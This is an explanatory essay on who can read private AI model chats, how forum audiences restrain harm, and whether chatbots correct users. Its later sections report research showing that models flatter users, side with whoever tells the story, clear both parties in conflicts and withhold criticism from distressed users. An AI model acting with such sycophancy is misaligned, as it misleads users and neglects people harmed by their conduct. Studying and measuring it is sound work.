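# Safeguards for private conversations with AI when there is no audience

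## Who can read a conversation with an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which is run by the American company OpenAI and has more than 900 million users. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work similarly. People use assistants to look up facts, draft letters and write software, and many also ask them about illness, debt, marriage or the law.

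On a public forum or a social network, strangers can read what someone writes and argue with it, report it or call a moderator. These protections are visibility-based, meaning they work only because third parties can see the words. An assistant chat is a conversation between one person and an AI model that no other user can see, so it lacks these protections. Having two parties and no onlookers is called dyadic privacy, whether or not the company behind the assistant can read the exchange. If a user asks for help tracking down a former partner, or talks himself into a delusion over several weeks, no onlooker can object or report it. Other safeguards would have to replace the audience, perhaps the model's own judgment, automated monitoring, human review, legal duties on companies or reports from families. How much most of these can do depends on who can read the conversation.

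### The path of one message

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she has not slept for a week and has stopped taking her pills. Her message goes to the provider, the company that runs the assistant and usually stores its conversations. In an ordinary consumer service, the model runs on the provider's computers and works on readable text. The provider therefore holds her message in a form its staff could read, although the assistant can reply without anyone reading it.

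OpenAI then stores the exchange on its own systems and those of outside service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. It may also send portions to those providers for safety work and for data annotation, in which people label text so that engineers can improve a model. A chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, after which OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days. The company may, however, keep a chat that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, or one that it needs for security or legal reasons. OpenAI repeated the legal exception when it explained to users how a court order in its dispute with *The New York Times* affected their data. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Under some of those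 policies, a chat that a human has reviewed can be kept for three years after the user deletes it, and a safety score for seven.

Automated systems may also scan the message. Classifiers do much of this scanning. A classifier scores a message or a whole conversation for signs of a given harm, such as suicide risk, and flags anything that scores above a threshold set by the provider. A harmless conversation that gets flagged is a false positive. The share of flags that are false positives depends on how good the classifier is and on the base rate, which is how common the harm is among everything the classifier screens.

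In 2023, a few weeks after launching a chatbot called My AI, Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, reported that 0.01% of the chatbot's replies, or 100 in a million, were "non-conforming", its label for text that touches on violence, explicit sex, illegal drugs, bullying and the like. A classifier that caught 99 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies would raise 9,999 false alarms. Because non-conforming replies are so rare, only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. Snap's figure is a poor guide to how many users are in danger, since it counts the chatbot's own replies, and among the most common non-conforming replies were those that repeated a user's rude word. But the same arithmetic applies to any rare harm.

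OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers read conversations for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who has asked for support or fix a fault in the product, to deal with legal matters, and to improve the model. It limits access to those with a need to know and logs every access. Users can opt out of only the last use, which is on by default for personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if a user who has opted out then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, the whole conversation may be used for training. Opting out also covers only new conversations, and earlier chats that were already eligible for training remain so, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026).

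All five providers in Christakis's comparison, including OpenAI, reserve the right to have humans read conversations. When Christakis collected the evidence in February 2026, only Gemini warned users of this in the interface where they type.

### Three meanings of "private"

Whether the message about the pills is private depends on what "private" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

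Chats with an AI assistant are normally *hidden from other users*, which is all that dyadic privacy requires.

A conversation may be *hidden from the provider's staff*. The company could read the chat, but its rules, access controls and logs keep most employees away from it most of the time. OpenAI's four reasons set the limits of this kind of privacy in ChatGPT.

A conversation may also be *technically unreadable by the provider*, because the model runs on the user's own device or because encryption keeps the company from reading it. The company never holds the text in readable form, so neither a policy change nor a curious employee can expose it. Christakis describes privacy under the previous condition as dependent on a promise, and privacy under this one as dependent on a constraint.

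Product features with reassuring names tend to offer less protection than the strongest safeguards. OpenAI's "locked chats" stay out of the sidebar, search results and notifications. This helps hide them from someone else who picks up the phone, such as a spouse, but doesn't affect whether the company may use them for training. A "temporary chat" stays out of both the history and training while it remains temporary, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

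The distinction matters for safety because a chat loses its audience as soon as other users cannot see it, but the provider may be able to substitute for that audience if it can read the chat. It can then scan conversations and, in rare cases, have a person look at one that a classifier has flagged. A provider without access has to rely on the model's behaviour and on what the user or someone close to the user chooses to report.

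Snap's 2023 statement explains why the company treats three kinds of communication in its app differently. Public posts have to go through moderation because they reach a large audience. Snap says it handles conversations between friends differently to help people feel comfortable when they talk to friends and family. It reasoned that a chatbot is "not a real friend", so it applies other rules to conversations with My AI. It keeps those messages unless the user deletes them, and it scans them with detection tools and reviews them to improve the product. Snap tells users about the retention before they start.

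To the user, a chat with My AI looks like a chat with a friend, in the same app and with no one else present, yet Snap gives itself much more freedom to look at it. One argument for this access is that My AI cannot call the sender or the sender's mother about an alarming message, as a friend could, so if any human is to notice, it will probably have to be someone at Snap. But Snap's main stated reason for keeping the history was to make the chatbot more fun and useful as well as safer, and access taken for that purpose does not necessarily mean that anyone will notice an alarming message.

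### What users expect, and Project Lily

The best direct evidence on what users think about the privacy of these conversations comes from a 2025 survey experiment. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US adults who used ChatGPT. When asked to classify 14 kinds of personal information, 60% called chatbot conversations sensitive and another 22% called them highly sensitive. Overall, respondents rated chats as more sensitive than emails and social media posts, less sensitive than text messages and phone calls, and about as sensitive as browsing history.

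Few of these users seem to have felt sure of confidentiality. On average, they rated the statement that their chats would stay private at 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). Answers varied a good deal, so a fair number of respondents must have leaned toward agreement. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% about their finances, and roughly a quarter had used it for mental health support. People tell their doctors things they consider highly sensitive, and nobody finds it paradoxical, so Tran and colleagues may be too quick to treat this as a gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. It is harder to explain why people confide in ChatGPT while doubting that it will stay confidential. The survey's answers on this point are ambiguous because the question did not define "private", so a respondent who disagreed might have been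 thinking of hackers, advertisers, the police or a company employee.

In the experimental part of the study, each participant rated 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who the recipient was, what the recipient wanted the data for, and whether the user knew. Ratings did not detectably depend on whether the chats went to a hospital or a big technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. They did depend on whether the user had been asked or informed, whether the data was anonymous, and whether someone had removed the personal details, but the effects were small. Leaving users uninformed lowered the rating of appropriateness by about 4 points out of 100, compared with asking for their consent in advance. Even with consent, anonymity and personal details removed, the researchers'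 statistical model estimated an average rating near 41, on the disapproving side of neutral.

The sample leaned towards men, Democrats and graduates, and hypothetical scenarios are a weak substitute for real ones. Christakis found no large, nationally representative study of what people believe happens to their chats, but cites a British study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

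In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the chatbot's replies to help improve the model. Reviewers looked for stock AI phrasing, condescension, stray emojis and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the facts or other people's interests call for disagreement. They also marked down replies in which ChatGPT posed as a human with a life of its own. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the work paid more than $50 an hour, and one reviewer called it "very rote".

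The contractors did not see usernames, and OpenAI first filtered the text to remove personal information, but the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details could still get through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers could also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. This summary sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and roughly where in the world they might live. Removing a name does little to protect someone's privacy if their town, hobbies and illness appear together on the screen.

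One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users did not know humans could read their chats and could hardly imagine it. OpenAI's help page does disclose human access for improving the model and advises people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed, but that page is separate from the box where people type. When 404 Media, the outlet that broke the story, asked OpenAI where it told users that humans might read their chats, the company did not answer until after publication, and then pointed to a help page. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. In Europe, removing names may not help OpenAI much. Constantin points to a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company's duty to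 inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them.

Project Lily shows that people can read an assistant chat without anyone looking out for the user. According to Tech Times UK, the review was separate from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. A contractor assigned the message about the pills would be judging the reply and would have no username to identify the sender. The review has some protective value, because a less sycophantic model may treat later users better, but it does not help the woman who has stopped taking her pills. Flagged chats go through a different safety review with different staff.

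### Audiences by accident

People sometimes make their chats with an assistant public by mistake. In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, added a "Discover" feed to its assistant, where people could share what they had asked. By June, users were publishing intimate exchanges there, apparently without realising it. UnHerd (2025) listed questions about genital injuries and a request for help cooperating with the authorities to get a shorter sentence. The usernames and profile pictures on these posts often led back to the users' social media accounts.

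It is unclear whether conversations were published by default. UnHerd reported that they were, but it also quoted a pop-up warning that "prompts you post" were public, which suggests that posting took a separate step. Either way, many people misjudged who would see their words, probably because nothing they knew about chatbots had led them to expect a feed.

Having these readers mostly embarrassed the Meta users and did not protect them the way a forum's audience can. People on a forum can hold back because they know others are watching, and someone can step in while the discussion is still going on. The Meta users did not know they had readers, so they had no such reason to hold back, and by the time a conversation appeared in the feed, the assistant had already answered.

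Tran and colleagues report that in August 2025 researchers found ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, after users had inadvertently shared them. The conversations contained passport numbers, medical records and employment histories. In December 2024, WotNot, a smaller chatbot company, exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs by leaving them in unprotected cloud storage.

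## What an audience does to prevent harm

Suppose a man writes on a local football forum that he knows where Saturday's referee lives and will be waiting outside her house. The forum has a few hundred regular readers and three volunteer moderators. The readers and moderators can limit the harm in five ways.

If a man is about to post a threat against a referee on a forum, the other members may *deter* him, since he knows the regulars will read it and remember who wrote it. If he posts it anyway, a reader can *detect* the threat and report it. Others can *correct* him by replying that he is frightening people and should take it down. When a moderator deletes the post and explains why, everyone following the thread *learns the norm*, including new members. Because other people saw the post, the forum can also *hold him to account* with a ban, or the referee can take a saved copy to the police.

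Deterrence depends on what the man believes about his readers, so it could work even if nobody were online. The other four functions work only if someone sees the post.

Forums carry out these functions through three safeguards that depend on visibility. One is social sanction, the disapproval, exclusion or loss of reputation that others impose on someone for breaking a norm.

| Safeguard | Who acts | What they have to see | What they can do |
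|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Any reader | The post | Alert a moderator or the police |
| Social sanction | Other members | The post, and a name they will recognise again | Argue, vote the post down, shun the poster |
| Moderator review | Volunteers or staff with special powers | The post, and often the thread and the poster's history | Delete the post, ban the poster, call the police |

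Moderator review is the easiest of these to reproduce in an assistant chat, because a provider's employee can read a flagged conversation even if no other user has seen it. Social sanction is the hardest, because no other members are there to think less of the user.

### Posted rules on Reddit

Some of the best field evidence that a community's norms can change what people write comes from Reddit, a site of discussion boards moderated by volunteers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment with the moderators of r/science, a board with 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 moderators. For 29 days, a program posted the board's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The message warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, and it said how many moderators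 there were. The moderators changed the board's code so that they could not tell which discussions had the message and would not judge those comments differently.

The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles, with 18,264 comments from people who had not commented there before. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules when the rules were not posted. Posting them raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average, contrary to the common worry that strict rules scare people away.

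Together, these two results mean that posting the rules improved the average newcomer comment but probably left moderators with more to delete. If a discussion would have drawn 100 newcomer comments without the rules posted, about 48 of them would have broken the rules. With the rules posted, it would draw 170, and about 66 would break them. Matias acknowledges that removals may have increased, and in his first analysis of the data (2016), total removals did rise by 36% in ordinary discussions. In the same analysis, he found the opposite pattern in question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where posting the rules cut newcomer comments by about 65% and removals by 29%. But there were only 24 such sessions, and they carried a longer message with different wording.

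Matias also could not tell whether the same people behaved better or the message drew in different people. He counted all removals equally, whether for an off-topic joke or a threat. Every discussion, with or without the message, had the same moderators and the same enormous readership, so the experiment measured the effect of announcing what the audience expects. It does not show what would have happened with no audience at all.

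Announcing norms doesn't always work. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people an imitation social media feed, with one of seven messages on entry. Some messages appealed to norms, and another drew attention to the reader's reputation. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. This may be because the imitation feed had no community, while r/science had moderators who deleted things. The two results also may not conflict, because Celadin and colleagues measured a different behavior, how people responded to other people's posts.

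### Bystanders who punish

Much of what an audience does depends on onlookers making an effort to respond to something that hasn't harmed them. In *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) tested whether people will do this when it costs them money.

In the first game, player A had 100 points and could give up to half of them to player B, who had none. Player C started with 50 points, watched, and could spend points to punish A. Each point C spent took three from A. The points were worth real money and the players were anonymous, so a purely selfish C would never punish. Yet at each transfer level below half, about 60% of the 22 people playing C chose to punish A, and they spent more the less A gave. When A gave nothing, C spent 14 points on average, so A lost 42. That left A with 58 points, so giving nothing was still more profitable than sharing equally, which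 would have left him with 50.

In another game, two players each chose whether to keep 10 points or give them to the other player, and the experimenters tripled any points given. Nearly half the bystanders punished a player who kept his points when his partner gave hers away. The average penalty was about 10 points, almost exactly what he had gained by keeping his points. When both players kept their points, only about a fifth of the bystanders punished.

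Victims punished much harder than uninvolved people did. In a direct comparison, for every 10 points by which A fell short of an equal split, the victim spent about 4.5 points on punishment and an uninvolved person about 2. When A faced the victim, A no longer profited from being mean. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports a similar gap between victims and bystanders in an experiment that held the number of players constant. Both groups also punished more when the offender would find out, which suggests that they partly wanted to send him a message.

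These results matter for assistant chats because the victim is usually missing, as well as the audience. If the angry football fan asks an assistant to help find the referee's address, neither the referee nor onlookers are there to step in, as they might have been on a forum.

Bystanders seem to be better than victims at teaching norms. In *The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020), participants saw someone get punished for an unfair split and then made a similar decision themselves. In both experiments, participants who saw a bystander punish the person were more convinced that unfair splits were unusual and unacceptable than those who saw the victim do it. A victim may just want revenge, so people learn more about the rule from a bystander's disapproval.

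People outside a laboratory, however, are probably not this willing to punish on a stranger's behalf. Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough (2018) argue in *The Unresponsive Avenger* that most of the evidence comes from games that encourage punishment. A player who is given points and has no other use for them may well guess that the experimenter hopes to see punishment. In their own experiments, people were on average not inclined to punish those who mistreated strangers, except under very specific laboratory conditions, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Humans might not be altruistic avengers after all, study finds* (2018).

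I think this criticism weakens the case for social sanction more than the case for reporting. Arguing with an angry man can be unpleasant, but pressing a report button takes almost no effort, and a forum needs only one reader to do it. If 300 people read the threat and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is over 99%. The true figure would be lower, because readers often assume that someone else has already reported it. An assistant chat has no readers who could report the threat.

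Onlookers also do best with clear cases. *Proof Under Reasonable Doubt* (Toribio-Flórez, Saße and Baumert, 2022) reports six studies in which people punished less when it was ambiguous whether anyone had broken a norm, and some of them worried about punishing unfairly. People on a forum would find it hard to misread a threat to wait outside someone's house, but they could easily ignore a man who spends weeks explaining that he has discovered a hidden code in the fixture list, because he might be joking.

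### Does feeling watched change behaviour?

In 2005 and 2006, psychologists began reporting that people behave better near a picture of a pair of eyes, but later reviews disagree about whether the effect exists. If it does, even a faint sense of an audience would be valuable, and it would be easy to supply in an assistant chat.

Stefanie Northover and three co-authors pooled experiments on generosity, most of which asked people to donate to charity or share money with a stranger. Northover reports in the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Can images of watching eyes increase generosity?* that images of eyes had no significant effect on how much people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 participants) or on whether they gave anything at all (27 experiments, 19,512 participants).

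Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, expected watching eyes to reduce bad behaviour more than they increase generosity, because lying or littering reliably damages a person's reputation, while giving a great deal does little extra for it. They pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that watching eyes cut the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%. They compare this with a 16% reduction in crime from security cameras, although deterring littering with a poster is quite different from deterring burglary with a camera.

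A larger and more recent analysis casts doubt on their explanation. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 216 results from 91 articles and found a small but statistically significant effect. On average, someone shown eyes would do more of the behaviour in question than about 55% of people who weren't. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that eyes work mainly against wrongdoing.

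In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) replies to the sceptics that the effect may be most fragile in artificial laboratory games and could still be real in some everyday settings. He co-authored the best-known study, which put pictures of eyes above an honesty box for coffee money. Northover's analyses left that study out by design, and so did Dear's, because nobody could tell whether the eyes had made honest people more generous or freeloaders more honest.

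A forum has actual readers, however, so studies of real observation are more relevant than studies of pictures. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) pooled 117 papers on whether people are more helpful or generous when others can see them. They are, but the correlation was only 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.17 in laboratories and 0.08 outside them. The correlation was 0.10 when people merely felt watched and 0.35 when others were present only to observe them. That last figure comes from only 12 results, and in one of the studies behind it the observers stood directly behind the participants, which is closer observation than any forum can provide.

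Observation also had a larger effect when people played repeatedly with the same partners (0.27) than when they played once (0.11). When the researchers analysed the important factors together, only repetition remained significant. This fits the claim in *Morality in the anthropocene*, a 2024 review, that punishment by bystanders works only when people have to go on cooperating with the same group. On this evidence, the football forum, with its few hundred regulars, should restrain people better than the comments under a popular video.

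Even a real audience sometimes has no effect. In an experiment reported in *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (2021), 355 people decided how much money to share. Those who decided in public felt more observed but gave no more than the others.

I think being seen has a real but modest effect, mostly among people who expect to meet again. Nearly all of this research concerns minor matters such as small sums of money and littering, which are very different from threats of violence. Still, it gives little reason to expect a provider's ability to read chats to deter anyone by itself, because the readers are out of sight, never reply, and will never meet the user. In *Big brother*, a 2024 study of surveillance, participants with several cameras pointed at them reported feeling only very mildly watched.

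### Disinhibition

People often say things online that they would not say face to face. Suler (2004) gave the standard account of why in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*. He distinguished *benign* disinhibition, in which people share secret fears or are unusually kind, from *toxic* disinhibition, in which they make threats, express hatred or visit the kinds of places online that they would avoid in real life.

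Suler listed six reasons people show less restraint online. People can hide who they are. Nobody can see them, and they can't see anyone frown. Replies may arrive hours later, so writers don't face an immediate reaction. Readers imagine a voice and character for a correspondent they can't see, until the exchange feels like talking to themselves. Some treat life online as a game with separate rules. Authority figures lose the clothes, manner and surroundings that make people careful around them.

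Suler's essay is theoretical. It draws on clinical ideas and on how people behaved in e-mail, chat rooms and message boards, and Suler reported no experiment. It describes conversations between humans, so only parts of it apply to a chat with an assistant. The user still can't see a frown. The sense of talking to oneself may well be stronger, since there is no other person whose separate life might intrude. Delay hardly applies, because an assistant answers within seconds. The user isn't always anonymous, since he may have an account in his own name, but he may feel anonymous if he never thinks about the provider.

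Much of the toxic behaviour Suler described took place in front of other people, which is a problem for the view that forums are the safe option. *Citizens Versus the Internet* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 44% of Americans had experienced online harassment and 66% had seen it happen to others. Those onlookers evidently did not deter it. An online audience of unseen strangers lacks much of what makes people behave well in person.

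### Does the audience need a substitute?

The case for replacing the audience has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Visibility restrains harm.
2. Assistant chats lack visibility.
3. People can come to, or cause, comparable harm through assistant chats.
4. So something must take the audience's place.

Visibility restrains harm on average, but an audience can also make harm worse. Readers of the football forum might cheer the threat on, post the referee's address, or turn on the wrong man because he has a similar username. Toribio-Flórez and colleagues found that ambiguity made people hold back, but in one of their studies, people who chose to resolve the ambiguity went on to punish more than people who had faced none. Audiences can also enforce bad norms. Newcomers to r/science learned what the community wanted from Matias's rules, and newcomers to a forum whose members admire starvation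 diets could learn its norms the same way. A person who leaves that forum for an assistant loses an audience but is probably better off. So visibility restrains harm in reasonably well-run communities, and safeguards for private conversations would need to replace only the useful work those communities do.

Other users cannot see a person's chat with an assistant. The provider usually can, which leaves room for detection and for holding someone to account, though it probably deters little. The lack of an audience also hides what the assistant says, and the assistant is a product that a company has put on the market. If someone on a forum tells a frightened woman to stop taking her medication, other members can see the advice and object to it. If an assistant gives her the same advice in a private chat, no other user sees it.

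One objection to the premise that the harm is comparable is that people have long written terrible things in diaries, confided in letters and typed alarming questions into search engines, and few people have thought that these needed an audience. By this reasoning, a chatbot may not need one either.

The usual objection to comparing an AI assistant with a diary or a letter is that the assistant answers, adapts to the user, and does so for a very large number of people. This objection clearly applies to the diary, which can't suggest a better plan or agree that the neighbours are spies. It mostly applies to the letter too, because the person who answers a letter may be horrified and call someone, and corresponds with only a few people. If ChatGPT gave dangerous encouragement to one in 100,000 of its 900 million users, that would be 9,000 people.

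Search engines are the hardest to distinguish from AI assistants, because they also respond, and to even more people. But a traditional search engine mostly points to pages that anyone can read, dispute or report, while an assistant writes a new reply for one reader, who can then ask about whatever was unclear. Search engines that put an AI-written answer above the links are somewhat more like assistants in this respect.

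Whether the harm is comparable depends on the kind of harm. Abuse and harassment need a target who receives them. If the football fan types his threat to an assistant and does nothing else, he hasn't frightened the referee, so the forum post would have been worse. Because the harm isn't comparable here, there is much less reason to find a substitute for the audience, though the message may still be a sign of what he plans to do next.

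The argument for some substitute for an audience is strongest when the user wants help with something he will do elsewhere, such as finding a referee's house, because the referee has no say in the conversation. Competent help makes harm to her more likely wherever he gets it. A stranger on a forum might become suspicious and warn someone, but if he asks an assistant in private, the referee may be the first other person to learn of the plan.

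The premise also holds when the person at risk is the user, for instance a man whose delusion grows over several weeks of conversation. Nobody is correcting him, and an assistant that keeps agreeing with him may do more harm than silence would. A public forum might not have helped him, though, because its members could have missed the signs or shared the delusion. His family and friends are the people most likely to notice, and they may not have been reading the forum.

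Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because being unobserved also has benefits. Suler points out that the traditional psychoanalyst sits behind the patient so that the patient can't see the analyst's reactions and will speak freely. Someone who has never told anyone about an assault, or about wanting to die, might tell an assistant. She would probably never have posted it on a forum under her own name, so no audience would have been there to protect her. Her realistic alternative to the chat is saying nothing, so a safeguard that scares her off could leave her worse off than no safeguard.

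It is hard to know how many people a safeguard would scare off. Tran and colleagues found in a survey that some people confide in ChatGPT despite doubts about its privacy, which suggests that the vague possibility of someone reading their messages does not stop everyone. The survey is weaker evidence of how people would react if they expected a call to the police.

The word "must" in the conclusion is therefore too strong for the user confiding something painful, unless the substitute can help her without exposing her. It is about right for the man looking for the referee's house, where his loss of privacy has to be weighed against someone else's safety. When an assistant gives the same bad advice to thousands of people, the company needs correcting more than the users do. Each user sees only one conversation and may not know that anything is wrong, so someone has to be able to look across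 many conversations.

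## Whether chatbots correct people as a community would

Two functions of an audience, correcting people and teaching them norms, require only words, so a chatbot seems well placed to take them over. But its provider wants users to come back, and so has a reason to avoid annoying them that a stranger on a forum doesn't have when telling someone he is in the wrong.

The obvious worry is sycophancy. Researchers first measured it with questions that have a right answer, such as whether a model agrees with a user who thinks Nice is the capital of France. For cases without a right answer, such as a quarrel between flatmates, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines *social sycophancy* as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others.

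The ELEPHANT benchmark measures four forms of sycophancy. A model may validate the user's feelings, hedge when clear advice would be better, accept a doubtful description of the situation, or take the user's side in a conflict, whichever side the user is on. The first three are often harmless or kind. The fourth is harder to excuse, because a model that tells both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong isn't applying any standard.

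### How training on approval can produce flattery

Developers commonly show people two replies to the same message, ask which they prefer, and train the model to give more replies like the preferred ones. If people slightly prefer hearing that they are right, this training rewards flattery, even if nobody at the company intended it.

Cheng and colleagues looked for this preference in the data developers use to train models. Across replies to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. A second dataset of 10,000 pairs showed a similar pattern. The differences are small, but training can amplify a small preference by reinforcing it many times. The preferred replies were no more likely to accept the user's framing, so a preference for such replies can't easily explain why the finished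 models accept it so often.

Companies also have reasons to discourage sycophancy. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it was sycophantic, and the reviewers on Project Lily marked down sycophantic replies.

### One dispute in two settings

On the Reddit board r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict from their own point of view and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with a verdict, usually "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole", and vote on each other's replies. Researchers generally treat the top-voted comment as the community's judgment.

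*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forum poster who took rubbish to a park, found no bins, and left the bags hanging on a tree branch. A commenter replied that the poster was in the wrong and explained that the park had no bins on purpose, because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home and bins can attract vermin. The reply states the rule and the reason for it as well as the verdict, so anyone else reading the thread learns the rule too. A reader who thinks the verdict is unfair can respond.

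GPT-4o's reply to the same account found the poster not at fault. It described the intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate, adding that public parks are normally expected to provide them. The poster would come away misunderstanding the rule and blaming the park.

Both the forum and GPT-4o had only the poster's account, with nothing from the person who had to get the bags down. GPT-4o's reply left out that person's side, which the commenter had considered.

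### How often models clear people the forum condemns

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models. Each model had to choose one of the two verdicts, and on average they cleared the poster in 51% of cases. A coin toss would have cleared 50%, so this result alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering posters or judging badly.

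The same study used two other sets of messages. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and models did so 48 percentage points more often. On 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document, a typical model took an explicit stand in only 1,432 replies. Models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a stand, which is roughly one in ten of all the statements. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be the average of the three gaps, 48, 51 and 47 percentage points.

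ELEPHANT offers a better test of flattery. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the poster, had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view, and asked the models for a verdict on both versions. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of conflicts. Random verdicts would do so in 25%, so the models as a group do lean towards whoever is telling the story.

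The rate varied widely between models, however. Llama-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, told both parties they were not at fault in 68% of conflicts. GPT-4o did so in 40%, GPT-5 in 22%, and Claude and Gemini still did so in 15%.

ELEPHANT also compares the models' longer replies with the forum's top comments on posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The models validated the poster 50 percentage points more often than people did, were indirect 57 points more often, and accepted the poster's framing 34 points more often. Gemini was again an exception, validating posters about as often as people did and challenging their framing more often.

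### Whether the forum is right

All of these comparisons except the two-sided test assume that the forum judges well, but it may not. People who choose to judge strangers on r/AmItheAsshole may be more critical than most. A top comment may get some of its votes for being early or funny. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users lean towards American and Western norms, so a forum elsewhere might reach a different verdict on a daughter who refuses to lend her parents money, for example. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, warn against treating the verdicts as objective moral truth.

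The 11-model comparison found the same pattern when it checked its results against the judgments of paid online workers, which makes it less likely that Reddit's users are merely eccentric. But wider agreement would not show that those judgments are right. A majority can be wrong about what people owe each other, and a model that always sided with it would be flattering the majority instead of the user.

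The two-sided test avoids most of this problem because it measures only consistency. But some quarrels are nobody's fault, so a person with settled norms could endorse both sides, although Cheng and colleagues argue that such a person would endorse only one. The test doesn't include the forum's verdict for such cases.

Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 points, but the rate remained substantial.

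*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole without relying on the forum's verdict. Each model first commented on "the narrator" as a third party, then received the same text as a message from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised 94% of the narrators, but withheld 27.7% of those criticisms when the narrator was the user. GPT-5 withheld 40.6% of its criticisms and a Llama model 46.3%. Models rarely criticised the user when they had not criticised the narrator, and Claude never did.

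Some of the drop may have come from the wording, because only the first request asked for a comment on someone's behaviour. Still, the result suggests that these models can often produce the criticism a community would offer, but are less likely to do so when the person who needs it is the user.

For most models, the gap grew when Li and colleagues added that the user had recently been in a particular mood. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects. In many of these cases, the model withheld judgment rather than openly siding with the user. A tactful friend might also put off criticism on a bad day, but can bring it up the following week.

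### Newer models and the apps people use

Most of these tests used an API, the interface for software developers, rather than the app on a user's phone. In 2026, Klem and Peters reran parts of ELEPHANT both ways on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, collecting 57,000 replies. The table shows the share of replies that counted as sycophantic, pooled across all four forms.

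| Model | Through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the API. Klem and Peters suspect that this is partly due to the hidden instructions companies add to make their apps warm and supportive, but their study's design could not confirm it. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its app, mainly because the app cleared both parties in 43% of conflicts, compared with 82.3% through the API. The pooled figures combine kindness and evasion, so they don't mean that ChatGPT misleads four users in five, but they suggest that API tests often understate how agreeable an assistant is with the public.

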